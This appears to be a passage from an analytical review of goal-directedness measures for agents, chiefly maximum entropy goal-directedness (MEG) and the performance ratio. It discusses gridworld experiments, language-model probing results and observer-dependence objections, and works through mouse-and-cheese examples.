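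They extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four along the top row and the back column, and computed an optimal policy for each length. They then measured each policy's MEG with respect to the reward it was optimal for, and searched for its highest MEG over a class of utility functions. They represented these functions with a neural network that takes the state as input and has one hidden layer of 256 units.

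| Goal squares | MEG for the environment's reward | Highest MEG found over the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues write that MEG for the true reward decreased as the task became easier. This is true up to three squares, but MEG is higher for four squares than for three. This increase can't come from the neural network's random starting point, because the calculation for a known reward doesn't use the network.

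One possible explanation is that enlarging a goal can make optimal play harder, even though it makes a good result easier to reach. Suppose two of four tunnels lead to equally good cheese. A mouse that always finds cheese has a MEG of log 2 = 0.693. If we put a slightly better piece in a third tunnel, a random mouse is more likely to find cheese, but only the third tunnel is now optimal, and a mouse that always takes it has a MEG of log 4 = 1.386. A new goal square close to the start could have a similar effect in CliffWorld, since reaching the goal sooner earns more reward. The number of goal squares therefore does not reliably measure how hard optimal play is.

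The highest MEG over the class stays between 32 and 36. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the optimal policy heading for the nearest goal squares even when the region is long, so that a utility function rewarding only those squares predicts it well. Their maps of where the agent spends its time support this. But the values in the last column are only lower bounds. They show that with two or more goal squares some utility function predicts the policy better than the reward does. They do not show that the policy for four squares is more goal-directed than the policy for two, because the search may have fallen short of the maximum by different amounts.

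The other experiment varied the agent's skill instead of the goal. The policies were ε-greedy, with a share ε of moves made at random.

| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | Highest MEG found over the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
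| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

As MacDermott and colleagues predicted, both scores fall towards zero when the policy becomes more random. The small rise at ε = 0.9 may mean that this policy does slightly worse than the uniform one, since unsigned MEG counts doing worse as avoidance.

The size of the first drop is more surprising. The optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8, but making a tenth of its moves random reduces this to 2.4, probably because of the cliff. Suppose a mouse chooses between cheese worth 1, nothing worth −1 and a trap worth −99, and picks at random one time in ten. It takes the cheese 93 per cent of the time, but the trap lowers its expected utility to −2.4. The most random policy with that expected utility takes the cheese only half the time, so the mouse's MEG is 0.308. If the utility function treated the trap as no worse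 than finding nothing, MEG would be 0.807. The search over the class can find a utility function that penalises the cliff less, which would explain why it still reaches 26.1 at ε = 0.1.

A low MEG for the stated reward can therefore mean that the agent is careless about rare disasters, even if it pursues the main goal consistently. The experiments do not show whether MEG ranks agents in the same order on easy and hard tasks, because each goal region had its own optimal policy and the ε-greedy policies were tested on only one region. Testing the same imperfect agents on all four regions would answer this. If the order stayed the same, an agent's score on one task would be some evidence of how it compares with other agents on other tasks.

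### Ability and effort

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* introduced the performance ratio. It objects that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with task performance, which arguably shows more about what an agent can do than about how willing it is to do it.

The objection is correct for a known utility function in a fixed Markov decision process. The agent's policy affects MEG only through its expected utility, so within one task signed MEG measures performance on a stretched scale.

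Scale invariance does not make MEG scores comparable between tasks. A mouse that always finds cheese has a lower MEG when more tunnels lead to the cheese. The score therefore reflects the task's difficulty as well as the mouse's performance, but it does not measure the mouse's ability.

An observer can sometimes account for ability by changing the causal diagram. Suppose mouse B always follows its nose, which points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time. In a diagram where the mouse sees the position of the cheese, its MEG is 0.193. In a diagram where it receives only an unreliable smell, following the smell is the unique optimal policy, and its MEG is 0.693. The observer has to test the mouse's nose separately to choose between the diagrams, which the performance ratio also requires. Poor planning is harder to represent this way, because the diagram specifies what an agent knows when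 it decides and not how well it can reason about it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difficulty can affect a language model's performance when the instruction stays the same. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from fully open to mazes without loops. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

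On average, 97.3 per cent of moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls had a larger effect, with 100 per cent of moves optimal on open grids and 66.6 per cent in the mazes.

Right moves are also more likely by chance in open grids, because usually two of the four moves bring the agent closer to the goal, while only one does in a maze without loops. One can roughly correct for this by treating each move as a separate choice between right and wrong moves and calculating its MEG. This gives 0.693 per move for an open grid with two right moves and 0.382 for the mazes, so the correction does not remove the difference. Either the model pursued the goal less strongly in mazes or it was less able to find the way.

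To look for evidence on this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activations, then worked out which moves would be optimal on that map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map, although the share was only 37.4 per cent in the mazes, where the model made the most errors.

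The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Averaged over grid sizes, the true grid accounts for 86.9 per cent of the model's moves and the reconstructed map for 82.5 per cent. Most of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map were right on the true grid, so the map often lacks information the model used. A mistaken map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid with a different goal or starting position, the model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 trials. It did change when they replaced activations in all layers at once. The probes therefore recover information about the grid but do not show that the model uses it in that form.

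Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, kept the difficulty the same and made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance over 300 pairs of grids. This fits the idea that performance varied with difficulty and not with incidental features of the layout. However, the researchers tested only one model on one kind of task, and they used its low reasoning setting because it otherwise did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids. Some of what looks like limited ability may therefore come from this setting.

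To separate ability from effort, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other. Blocking a mouse's nose should reduce its ability to find cheese, and feeding it beforehand should reduce its interest. If the diagram shows the mouse observing the cheese's position, MEG will fall in both cases. The performance ratio should fall only for the well-fed mouse, provided that feeding does not change the result of the separate test of its nose.

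Even a successful test of this kind would apply only to the stated goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* points out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring every block carefully. A low ratio could therefore result from strong pursuit of a different goal.

### What the observer decides

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measurement partly from Dennett's theory that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour well. Their example of a mouse in a grid without cheese supports a narrower conclusion. MEG is zero there whatever the mouse does, but adding cheese would show whether the mouse goes to it. The ambiguity therefore comes from the chosen environment rather than the observer's attitude.

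Many of their questions about what the mouse wants have the same kind of answer. They imagine a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If the cheese is always the only yellow object, "get the cheese" and "get something yellow" both have a MEG of 0.693. An experimenter can tell them apart by putting white cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. If this happens in one trial in ten and the mouse always goes to the yellow object, "get something yellow" still scores 0.693, while "get the cheese" falls to 0.368. If it happens in half of the trials, "get the cheese" scores 0.

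MacDermott and colleagues recognise this dependence on the situations that arise during testing, and warn that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single early choice leads the agents to different places. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors and then has ten chances to go to the cheese behind whichever one it enters. Its policy is to go to the cheese every time behind the left door and to move at random behind the right one. Its MEG is 6.93 if it enters the left door and 0 if it enters the right, although the rest of the policy is the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour under deliberate changes to the environment could separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. For example, the hypothesis that an agent's goal is to "get something yellow" passes such a test if it still predicts the agent's behaviour after the experimenter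 moves the objects around.

The choice of target variables is harder to settle by experiment, because an observer cannot test a goal that has not occurred to them. MacDermott and colleagues caution that MEG may be misleadingly low if an agent pursues something nobody measures. For example, when Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to a grid, the language model they were testing picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. These moves look like random errors if the utility function depends only on reaching the goal, but some look purposeful if it can also depend on the key. Adding variables cannot lower the highest MEG over all utility functions, so an observer should check whether the larger set of variables still gives better predictions on new behaviour.

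Looking inside a system might suggest which variables to include. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, because classifiers they trained on the weights of up to 1,000 small networks failed to identify which of two tasks each network had learned. But Arghal and colleagues used probes on activations instead of weights, and these located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. The failure with weights is therefore not good evidence that goals cannot be read from a network's internals. A model can also represent a location without having it as a goal, so a variable found inside a model is only a candidate for inclusion.

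When other agents are present, the observer must also choose how to model them. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for the same cheese and decide simultaneously, and argue that modelling how each reasons about the other quickly becomes intractable. An observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse's policy as part of the environment, but the first mouse's score then depends on that policy. Suppose the first mouse always goes right and gets the cheese only if the second goes left. If the second mouse always goes left, the first has a MEG of 0.693. If the second goes each way half the time, the first mouse's choice makes no difference to its expected utility and its MEG is 0.

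Abel and colleagues group the observer's choices into a "reference frame". It specifies the boundary between agent and environment, the variables used to decide whether the agent causes its actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Moving the boundary alone can change the score. The mouse with the poor nose scores 0.193 if the nose is part of the mouse and 0.693 if it is part of the environment.

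*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a drawback of the view, but it does not show that the view is false. Although the results depend on the frame, they are not a matter of opinion, because two observers who place the nose outside the mouse, list the same actions and use the same utility function will calculate the same MEG.

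A good measure should not depend on the unit of utility, because changing the unit leaves the question the same. Moving the boundary, however, changes the question from how well the whole animal finds cheese to how consistently it follows its nose, and a measure that gave the same value for both would lose information.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Several laboratories could test how much the remaining choices matter in practice by independently choosing the boundary, actions and target variables for the same set of agents, then comparing their rankings. Close agreement would mean that reasonable choices lead to similar conclusions, while wide disagreement would support Rajcic and Søgaard, even though every laboratory had used a scale-invariant measure.
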